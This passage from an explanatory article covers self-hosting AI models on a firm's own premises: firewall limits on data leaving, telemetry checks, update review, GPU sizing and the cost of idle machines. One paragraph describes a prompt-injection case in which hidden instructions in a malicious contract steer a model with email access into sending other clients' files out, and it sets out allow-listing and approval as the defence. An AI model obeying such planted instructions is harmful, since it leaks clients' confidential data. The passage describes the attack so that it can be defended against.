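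P = t / T

If somebody has the case open for one hour in a 30-day month, an inspection at a random time has a 1 in 720 chance, or about 0.14%, of catching them. With good seals, inspectors can still see weeks later that the case was opened.

### Checking that nothing leaves the site

By contrast, the customer worries that the vendor's machine might send the customer's data away. The customer can check this far better than a cloud user can, because every cable out of the building runs through the customer's own network.

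The simplest way to test whether a model runs on site is to disconnect the machine from the network. If the model still answers, the computation is local. A failure proves little, because the system may have stopped only because it couldn't renew a lease over the network. Even if the model passes, the machine could still store prompts and send them after someone reconnects it.

During normal operation, the customer can block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses, such as the key service and the update server, and log all other outgoing connection attempts. The model server should also have no route to the firm's other computers. Lee told Zorz that dividing a network this way reduces risk more per dollar than monitoring AI tools does.

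The permitted connections are usually encrypted, so the firewall shows their destination, time and size but not their content. The size sets a limit on what could have left. A page of a contract has about 3,000 characters and compresses to roughly 1 KB, so a vendor that receives 10 MB of usage data a day could be receiving

10 MB / 1 KB = 10,000 pages

a day. By contrast, 500 GB of weights would take 50,000 days to leave at that rate, or about 137 years. The same cap is therefore useless for keeping contracts in and very good at keeping weights from an outside hacker. The model owner can't rely on it against the customer, who controls the firewall.

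To check the content of telemetry, the automatic reports that software sends to its maker, the customer has to see it before it is encrypted. The contract could require the VM to pass these reports in readable form to a relay that the customer runs. The relay would keep a copy and forward only agreed fields, such as temperatures and error counts. Crash reports need the closest checking because they can contain pieces of memory, which may include parts of prompts. If the vendor insists on encrypting reports inside the VM, the customer has to read the source code instead.

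Russinovich (2026) proposes a "virtual data diode" for confidential computing in the cloud. It controls network access and is meant to stop data from leaving even if an attacker has taken over the service. A physical data diode, which lets signals travel in only one direction, could let updates into a customer's site and nothing out. But it would also block the exchange with a remote key service, so the site would need a local key service.

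A traffic record covers only the software that was running at the time, so the customer should hold back each update, compare its measurements with the reviewed code, and watch its traffic on a test machine before approving it. This delay can conflict with the owner's interests. If the owner withdraws approval from the old version before the customer finishes its review, the model stops at the next restart or lease renewal, so the contract should set a review period.

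Data can also leave without using the network, for example on a failed disk returned for repair. KBY Technologies suggests asking AWS which staff can enter the data center or connect remotely, what logs and telemetry leave, and what happens to the data and hardware when the contract ends.

A firm that lets its model send email can leak files even if the vendor is honest and the network is clean. Microsoft warns that hidden instructions in a document can steer a model into misusing tools it has permission to use. A malicious contract could get the model to email out other clients' files, and attestation would still show the approved software running the whole time. Microsoft recommends a separate program that allows only listed actions and requires independent approval for the most serious ones.

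### What self-hosting costs and what it can run

According to KBY Technologies, AWS has not published a price, a minimum commitment or a list of countries for Claude on customers' premises. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that a company that builds its own system has to buy servers, storage and networking equipment and employ engineers who can run them. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* says that installing and maintaining the hardware takes people on site.

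The size of the model determines how many GPUs a customer needs at minimum. If a model has N parameters, each takes b bytes and each GPU has M bytes of memory, then

GPUs ≥ N · b / M

A model with 120 billion parameters at half a byte each needs 60 GB of memory, which fits on one 80 GB H100. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 GB, or at least 13 H100s. Servers often hold eight H100s, so the customer would buy two servers. Long prompts need additional memory.

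Idle time can cost more than the choice of model. If a machine costs h per hour and can produce r tokens per hour, and the customer uses a share u of its capacity, then

cost per token = h / (r · u)

A law firm that uses its machine for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, at a fifth of capacity, has u ≈ 0.06, so each token costs about 17 times as much as on a fully busy machine. A cloud provider can fill the idle hours with other customers' requests. Microsoft calls the extra cost of dedicated machines the "isolation tax". It has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells shared cloud capacity, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

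Customers who choose open weights also give up some capability, because the best open models are some months behind the leading proprietary ones. An AI Factory narrows that gap by giving customers access to Claude models. Wheatley reports that they can choose Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, and that Fable is available only in some regions. Amazon says the organizations looking to use the service include a Turkish bank, a Brazilian legal technology company and the oil company Petrobras.

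The Hamburg firm is probably too small for that. It could run an open model with 120 billion parameters on one GPU, and the model should be good enough for many contract summaries. But someone at the firm would have to patch the server, check the downloads and monitor the firewall.
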